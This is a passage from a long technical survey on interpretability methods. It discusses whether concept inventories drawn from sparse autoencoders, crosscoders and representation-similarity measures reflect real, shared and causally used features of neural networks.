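To find a manifold from the latents alone, one has to work out which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues group latents that point in similar directions. This can miss some of them, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and when two latents capture a circle, they may be perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by joint activity. In the artificial data, groups based on Ising couplings lined up with the true manifolds. For Llama, they compared five measures of similarity on only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, as did the probability that one latent is active given that another is, but cosine similarity did not. Applying the method to a whole dictionary without labels, they found groups for temperature, colours and political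 bias, and one they had not been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is.

Grouping latents by joint activity can mislead when separate concepts tend to occur together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested two other ways of grouping latents by their activity, on artificial data with 128 known shapes. When the shapes occurred independently, the groups recovered an average of 60% and 65% of each shape's variance, compared with 36% for single latents. When some shapes tended to occur together, the groups' averages fell to 41% and 59%. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping after training as "a workaround".

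### Between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through a set of points doesn't show that the network uses the positions between them. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether it does by steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output. For temperature, they sorted activations into bins, averaged each bin and moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. Colours, ages, years and days gave similar results.

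Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the weekdays in the same model more closely. When they steered at layer 28, near the output, behaviour changed fairly smoothly. When they steered at layer 2, behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The seven days behaved like separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but those for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted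 hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the representation moved towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc. In web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, and after the researchers subtracted that common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

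If the data occupy only seven positions on the circle, seven latents that point at the days have no error. Rotating them by half a step, about 26°, raises the average squared error to 0.19, so latents for individual weekdays would not be arbitrary. The rotation argument applies only to a concept whose values fill the curve, as those of colour or temperature might. Gupta and colleagues did not test such concepts, and they point out that weekdays, being discrete, were especially likely to show the step-like pattern. They also acknowledge that the words for the days in the model's output account for a substantial part of it.

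### Fitting shapes directly

Newer methods build the shapes into the dictionary. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed block-sparse featurizers, which replace single latents with blocks of several directions. The encoder selects a few blocks, and each selected block can use all its directions, with positive or negative strengths. The length of a block's code measures how strongly the concept is present, and the individual strengths locate the activation on the shape. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the selection nor the reconstruction, so the unit is the subspace rather than any axis within it. On synthetic data built from sums of manifolds, single blocks recovered 93 to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

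Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks have some of the same problems as latents. They trained ten block-sparse featurizers that differed only in their seed. In a counterpart of feature splitting, some shapes split between two blocks, each holding a different part. Which shapes split depended on the seed, and changing the number of blocks did not help. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one run, so the method can represent all of them, but not reliably. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

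The researcher also has to choose a block size. With three-dimensional blocks, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate line features in one block, and every method they tried for training a mixture of sizes failed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a penalty that lets each block shrink to fit its feature. The data partly constrain this choice. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block on the image model DINOv3, the blocks used only about three on average.

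Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the latent itself. An ordinary latent measures an activation along one direction, while a bilinear latent can add up squared measurements along several. With two perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one, its activity is

z = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

At angle θ on a circle of radius 1 in their plane, this is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so a single latent is equally active everywhere on the circle. Any other perpendicular pair in the plane gives the same function, which removes the ambiguity of the eight latents. A sphere needs three squared terms. With unequal or negative weights on the terms, a latent can pick out ellipsoids and hyperboloids. However, x and −x give the same value, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish an activation from its opposite.

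Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Qwen 3.5, a small language model. Latents that combined a few squared terms reconstructed the activations better than latents with only one, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of these latents. Removing the limit on the number of terms improved reconstruction further, but most latents then spread over many dimensions, so the compact shapes had appeared only because training limited the number of terms.

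The latents also varied between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, while the spaces they jointly covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. So replacing directions with surfaces does not by itself produce a stable list. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing these latents changes the model's behaviour.

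### What an inventory would list

If a concept's values fill a curve, an inventory should list the curve once, with a coordinate for the position along it. Splitting the curve into eight arcs and listing each one would suggest eight concepts, and removing one arc would leave most of the concept in place. Bhalla and colleagues blame this mismatch for the poor results of steering with single latents, which push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

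The pieces of a curve can still be worth recording. The curve neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 each cover a narrow range of orientations, and SAE latents divide the orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers all 360°, and they regard the separate SAE latents as artefacts of the method. But the neurons are part of the network, so the ranges they cover are not arbitrary, and an inventory that listed only the full curve would omit those ranges.

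It is also unclear how many concepts are curved. Bhalla and colleagues studied nine in Llama: colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. They describe days as a circle, years as a helix, colours as a bowl-like surface and four of the others as lines. A line may still bend through several dimensions, in which case one direction cannot represent it. Most of the data came from prompts that varied one concept at a time, so the results do not show how common such shapes are among everything a model represents. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed others. Bhalla and colleagues use the word "manifold" for curved structures that activations appear to lie on. They call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope", and treat the strict mathematical definition as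 a working assumption.

Choosing a family of shapes brings back some of the observer's influence. Dooms and colleagues warn that when a method assumes a fixed geometry, its latents reflect that assumption more than the structure of the data. A researcher who looks for flat blocks or ellipsoids will get the shape they looked for. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from objects in images, which made the groups more coherent than those of three comparable methods, but this guidance is also the researcher's choice.

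Even a researcher who knew the exact geometry would have to decide how to divide it into units. Suppose a network represents the day of the week and the month as circles in two perpendicular planes. Whenever a text mentions both, the two angles specify a point on a torus. One inventory could list two circles and another a single torus, and both would reconstruct the activations perfectly. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the circles are two features if the angles vary independently. In a collection of texts where Mondays were especially common in September, the angles would be slightly dependent, and someone would have to decide how much dependence makes them one feature. Engels and colleagues concede that such degrees of reducibility may be subjective.

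## Whether separately trained networks share features

The comparisons across seeds used dictionaries retrained on the same network. If the network is retrained too, it might not develop the same features. In 2020, after work on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which is that separately trained networks tend to develop the same features and connect them in similar ways.

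If two networks start from unrelated random weights and both develop a feature for Arabic script, chance is a poor explanation. So are the researcher's preferences, provided that the method could have given a different answer for each network. The cause must be something the networks have in common, and if it is the structure of the world behind the data, researchers find features rather than impose them. Universality also matters in practice. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, mention the hope of a "periodic table" of circuits that researchers could consult for each new model.

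"Universal" can mean that two networks give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, carry the same information, or contain individual components that do the same job. For instance, two networks could both keep track of a word's position in the text without either having a single neuron for it.

### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models with different seeds but the same architecture and training text, which made matches more likely. They ran 100 million tokens through all five models and, for each neuron, looked for the neuron in every other model whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

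With so many candidates, some will correlate well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other model, which keeps the layer's information but scrambles its individual neurons. They used the correlations from this second search as a baseline, subtracted them from the original correlations, and looked for neurons with an average excess above 0.5. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify, since its excess is 0.6.

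In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Most of these universal neurons were easy to interpret. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, tracked such neurons during training. It reports that more than 80% of them stayed universal at later stages, and that removing them significantly increased the model's loss.

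The models could share many features despite the low percentages. If networks store features in superposition, two of them could use the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions, much as latents can vary from one dictionary to another.

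### Matching latents across models

SAE latents are a more natural unit to compare, but cosine similarity doesn't work across models. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the angle between a direction in one model and a direction in the other is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, the axes of two separately trained networks have no fixed relation.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead paired latents that were active on the same tokens, which required both models to tokenize text the same way. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained.

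Next they tested whether the remaining latents were arranged the same way in both models. One measure, SVCCA, is the correlation between the paired directions after linear transformations have brought them into agreement. For a middle layer from each of the two Gemma models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, was only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. So the arrangements are related, but one is far from a rotated copy of the other.

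The score of 0.70 applies only to a minority of pairs, because the filter kept only those that respond to some of the same words. For two versions of Llama 3, the filter kept 7% of the pairs, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. Groups of latents for a single topic often matched well. In the Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Country latents also matched in Pythia, but in Gemma their score did not differ significantly from chance. Lan and colleagues conclude that some groups of features may be universal, while a notable fraction of latents are specific to one SAE. We cannot tell from their design whether those latents reflect the network or only the dictionary, which would vary with the seed even if the network stayed the same.

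### One dictionary for several models

Accidents in either dictionary can affect the results when latents are matched after training. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning a single sparse code for two models. Each of its latents has one strength but two directions, one for each model. A latent belongs to one model if the other model's direction shrinks almost to zero, and researchers count it as shared if the two directions have similar lengths.

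*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies a crosscoder to two language models trained independently from scratch. One was an ordinary (dense) model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared latents and only 910 specific to the mixture of experts. Significantly more were specific to the dense model.

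These numbers probably exaggerate the overlap. According to the same study, the standard training objective overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially. One likely reason is that a shared latent can reduce the reconstruction error in both models, whereas an exclusive latent reduces it in only one, so training favours shared latents when the dictionary has limited space. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a remedy that reserves 10% of the latents for what the models share and penalises these less for being active often, which leaves the other 90% freer to specialise.

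*SharedSAE* (2026) extends the idea to four language models, whose combined "votes" determine which latents are active. One model, Gemma, supplied 93% of the total vote before rescaling and 25% after it. The shared code explained 60% of the variance across models when training included a term that rewards reconstruction across models, but only 4% without that term. A common dictionary is therefore possible, but researchers have to train for it explicitly.

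### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other researchers compare whole representations without trying to identify features. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions, so each image-caption pair had a position in both activation spaces. The score for a pair is the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours in one space that are also among its ten nearest in the other. Two shared neighbours give a score of 0.2, while unrelated models would average 10/1,023,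 or about 0.01. The overlap grew as the language models improved.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation, position and scale. It also grew with model size, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score higher even when they share nothing. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after someone randomly shuffles which caption goes with which image:

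√(r₁r₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of items, and r₁ and r₂ measure how many dimensions each model effectively uses. With 1,024 items, two models that each use 100 dimensions score 0.10 by chance, and two that use 500 score 0.49. Depth also raises the score expected by chance, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by recomputing the best score many times with shuffled captions. They find a threshold τ that about 95% of the shuffled scores do not exceed, and convert the observed score s into

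max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

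### How much of the convergence survives

Calibration can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3, and a large one has a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. After calibration, the small model scores 0.29 and the large one scores 0.20. This correction is fair if the large model's score was mostly chance. But the pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, even if the observed maximum came from a different pair.

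Shi, Han and colleagues measured the consequences in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The trend in neighbour overlap is also uncertain. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, normalising the activations differently changed the trend from 0.84 to −0.92. Two of the families also contain only three model sizes, too few to establish any trend.

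In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object to the word "local". They connected all the items in each space by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This agreement remained after calibration and generally rose with model capacity, but it weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. However, Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the earlier one.

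The number of items matters more. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased it from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model in each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In a small collection, an item may have the same neighbour in both models because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. The overlap remained stable when the neighbourhood was 1% of all items instead of a fixed ten. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the members of a category differently.

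All these measures compare items rather than features, so they give only indirect evidence about concept inventories. For that reason, Lim and colleagues describe the resemblance between the hypothesis and their finding that crowded latents recur as an analogy. Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show whether a correct dictionary has one entry for dogs or an entry for each breed. If every distance between activations were the same in both networks, one set of activations would be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other. Any two dictionaries that fit the first network equally well would, after the same change, fit the second equally well.

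### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's concepts determine its own. Their "latents" are latent variables, unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes, and not entries in a dictionary. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

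- mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
- redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone

Temperature is an approximate example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two separate regions gives the temperature. Given the temperature, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting the details of the other.

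Under the theorem, a natural Λ is a function of any variable Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ because either observation reveals it, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Only natural variables have this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as the latent variable. Each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be computable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

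The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the recorded side. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can work out the recorded side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

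Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes the stronger claim that the world contains many such summaries and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for the second part. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, which makes it useful to a system with limited capacity. It is also the most that one can learn from either observation alone, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with missing inputs. This argument does not show that natural latents are common. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that each fully reveals and are otherwise independent.

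The assumption of equal predictions is also fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would move either one to the other's view, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* partly repairs this by requiring that a latent variable stay natural when the probabilities of the competing views change, which makes it natural under each view separately. A commenter on the original post replied that Alice and Bob believe very different things, so their concepts should differ.

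For concept inventories, the theorem's most important limit is that it guarantees only that Alice's concept can be computed as a function of Bob's, not that Bob's inventory lists it. For example, if Bob's variable is the complete record of the first 1,000 flips, it determines the recorded side, but Bob has no separate entry for that side. The agents must also already agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂.

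### What the agreement could reflect

Wentworth and Lorell cite the work of Huh and colleagues as evidence that AI systems largely converge on common concepts, but any of several similarities in how the networks were designed and trained could also explain the convergence. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, nearly all use the same basic architecture, and most learn to predict the next token. For example, the comma neuron is universal among the GPT-2 models, but commas are a convention of writing, and the tokenizer produces the tokens that contain them.

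Shi, Han and colleagues show that a detail of training can be enough. Their example is a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input x by a matrix E to get an internal representation and then by a matrix W to rebuild the input. For any invertible matrix V,

WEx = (WV⁻¹)(VE)x

so the internal representation can be stretched by V without changing the output. Data alone cannot fix the internal distances. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances, however many examples they learned from. With weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. The data came from the same source in both cases, so the agreement on distances came from the penalty. Larger networks fit this account less neatly. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours without weight decay, which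 the researchers had not predicted.

Comparing vision models with language models removes some shared causes, since their inputs and training objectives differ. The models still agree on broad categories, which the tokenizer cannot explain. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and describe the same kinds of things, so the categories could come from human interests as much as from divisions in the world. A better test would use networks trained on data that people had not selected or described, but none of these studies used such networks.

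Shared training text does less to weaken the more modest conclusion that researchers found a feature rather than imposed it. If two networks both have a feature for commas because both learned from punctuated text, the feature is still present in both. A shared method of analysis is a greater threat to this conclusion, because a filter that keeps only similar pairs, or an objective that favours shared latents, can make the networks' features look more alike than they are.

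The features in a correct inventory of one network don't have to appear in other networks. The roughly 96 to 99% of neurons that failed Gurnee and colleagues' universality test are still part of their own network's computation, so an account of that network would have to include what they do.

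## Whether the network uses the listed features

An entry belongs in a network's inventory if the network computes with it. Training an SAE does not test whether the network does. The SAE compresses activations, which depend on the text as well as the network, and the compression method can add its own patterns. A latent that is active whenever a text mentions chess may correspond to a variable in the network's computation, or it may exist only because texts about chess share a vocabulary.

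### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method gives the same results on a trained network and one that has learned nothing, those results can't be evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE by how well each description identified the tokens that activated its latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The usual measures of reconstruction were often similar too.

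In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. The descriptions of the latents then did little better than guessing. So SAEs do not produce describable latents from every input, but consistent input can be enough even when the network is untrained.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z is the sparse code. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

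Wx = (WD)z

which has the same sparse code and a new dictionary, WD. An SAE trained on the output can recover z even though W contains nothing learned. Real layers are not linear, and in some of Heap and colleagues' small experiments, a random network made its input look even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The latents of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has a spread of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Latents from the untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to single words such as "trainers" or "papers". Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different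 tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Commenters in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* say the scores are similar because "active on this word" is the easiest description to write and to check, so a dictionary full of such latents scores well. They also quote an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. That SAE had many single-token latents, including ones for "span" and "nature", but the researchers could not make sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues cite work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one.

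The result therefore undermines average description scores as evidence of learned features, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't claim it does. It also distinguishes the information a network carries from the information it uses, either of which an inventory might report. A random network carries the information that the current word is "papers", so a latent for that word is accurate, but the network makes no sensible use of that information.

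### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained network but randomized part of the dictionary. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One baseline fixed every latent's direction at random and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, and trained the directions. A third trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

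The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. The probing score measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers copied some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

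| Dictionary in Korznikov and colleagues | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the latents were accurate in 90% of cases for the fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

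Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline does well on everything. The baseline that equals the trained SAE at editing is worse at probing, and the one that comes closest at probing is much worse at editing. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Some of the remaining ties may reflect imprecise tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that even the measures it does not reject are noisy and poor at separating better SAEs from worse ones.

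The third baseline is also not fully random, because training can put a good deal of information into its directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas the best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from about 0.6 to about 0.3. Under that limit, editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

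Random directions can get good probing scores because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will probably track any given concept fairly well by chance. A researcher who finds a "French" latent by searching a large dictionary has to show that it tracks French better than the best latent in a random dictionary does.

Tests on artificial data show more directly that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

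### The text the SAE learns from

The activations come from running the network on a collection of text, so the choice of text also shapes the dictionary. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistics, from features of the model, which its computations use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and adds them. If y happens to equal x² in every example, the activations trace out a parabola, and an SAE may devote many latents to pieces of it, even though the network doesn't use this relationship. With different examples, the parabola and its latents would disappear, even if the network's weights stayed the same.

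Apollo's researchers report that the latents they find depend heavily on the text used to train the SAE. Potts (2026), in the annotated song lyrics *Methodological disaster zone*, regards the choice of text as a hidden form of supervision, because it steers a supposedly free search towards what the researcher hopes to find. Potts cites *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) for evidence that SAEs trained on text from one task do better on tests of that task than general-purpose SAEs. Potts adds that when a general-purpose dictionary has no latent for a concept, researchers using SAEs can find out whether the network has that concept only by changing the set-up and training again.

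But no choice of text would be neutral. A commenter on Apollo's essay points out that a network's weights alone don't show what its categories refer to, and the same weights could be safe for one kind of input and dangerous for another. Someone who wants to know how a model handles medical questions has good reason to train the SAE on medical text, but should then present the result as an inventory of what the model represents on such text.

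Apollo's researchers describe another problem, which choosing different text cannot fix. Suppose ten ReLU neurons receive a number x, and the next layer approximates x² by taking a weighted sum of their outputs. The sum depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and not on the nine directions perpendicular to it. Training an SAE on the ten neurons' activations does not favor that direction, because the training doesn't use the next layer's weights.

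### Changing the activations

Interventions test whether the rest of the network uses a latent. The usual ones are ablation, which removes the latent's contribution, and steering, which strengthens that contribution or adds the latent's direction where it was absent. If the network uses a supposed "French" latent, ablating it should make French text harder for the model to predict, and steering with it should make the model write more French.

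*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* separates three levels of evidence and uses refusal to show that evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. If a model's activations predict whether it will refuse a request, they contain information about refusal. This could be because an earlier layer represents something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal on the tested prompts, though other mechanisms may exist and the effect may differ on new prompts. The third level concerns what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences.

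Showing that a latent affects the model's output also doesn't confirm the latent's label. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the latent for the word "short", the model became worse at naming the word's first letter, although no one would have labeled that latent "starts with S".

Some interventions change the output through parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose an activation has two entries, p and q. Entry p is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. Entry q is always 0 on real text, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher tests the direction halfway between the two axes. They take the activation for an English text, (−1, 0), and replace its component along that direction with the corresponding component of the activation for a French text, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Because q is now 1, the output changes, and the researcher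 may conclude that the network uses this direction to represent French, even though it uses neither entry for that purpose.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues recount a debate about such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues argued that these pathways can make an explanation misrepresent the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation could still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. This reply does not settle what the network does without intervention.

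### Matching an algorithm to the network

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm instead of a single latent. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, says which part of the network holds each variable, and checks whether the algorithm and the network respond alike to matching interventions. For example, a network might receive two pairs of items and output "true" when the items match in both pairs or in neither. A candidate algorithm first computes whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two answers.

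To test it, the researcher runs the network on an input where both pairs are equal, so the answer is "true". They then run it on an input with an unequal left pair, and copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds "left pair equal" from the second run into the first. The algorithm now compares "false" with "true" and returns "false". If the network's output also changes to "false", the test succeeds for these inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

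Méloux and colleagues asked whether tests like this leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can run on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's output is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. If every output above 0.2 counts as "true", the neuron is an OR gate, but if only outputs above 0.6 count, it is an AND gate. An interpretation of the whole circuit is valid if applying each neuron's gate to the true/false values of the neurons feeding into it always gives that neuron's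 own true/false value. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with algorithms and looking for matching places in the network. One way to compute XOR is "a or b, but not both", which requires the values of "a or b" and "a and b". Another is "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are true, both intermediate values are true in the first algorithm and false in the second. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. An inventory of this tiny network could therefore pass the same test while listing different features, depending on which algorithm the researcher tried.

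The totals depend partly on the counting method, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But the algorithms conflict however the circuits are counted, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

A network with only two true-or-false inputs may also be unusually easy to reinterpret. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model performs far more tasks than that, so fewer explanations might fit its behaviour. But larger networks allowed more explanations for the same task. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the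 problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

### When any algorithm fits

In these experiments, each variable had to occupy particular neurons. That requirement is too strict for language models because of superposition, so researchers usually transform a layer's activation first and then assign the new coordinates to variables. The most common method learns a rotation, consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. But causal abstraction does not require the transformation to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

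They proved that, with no limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under conditions they consider reasonable:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can
- no layer loses information about the input
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order

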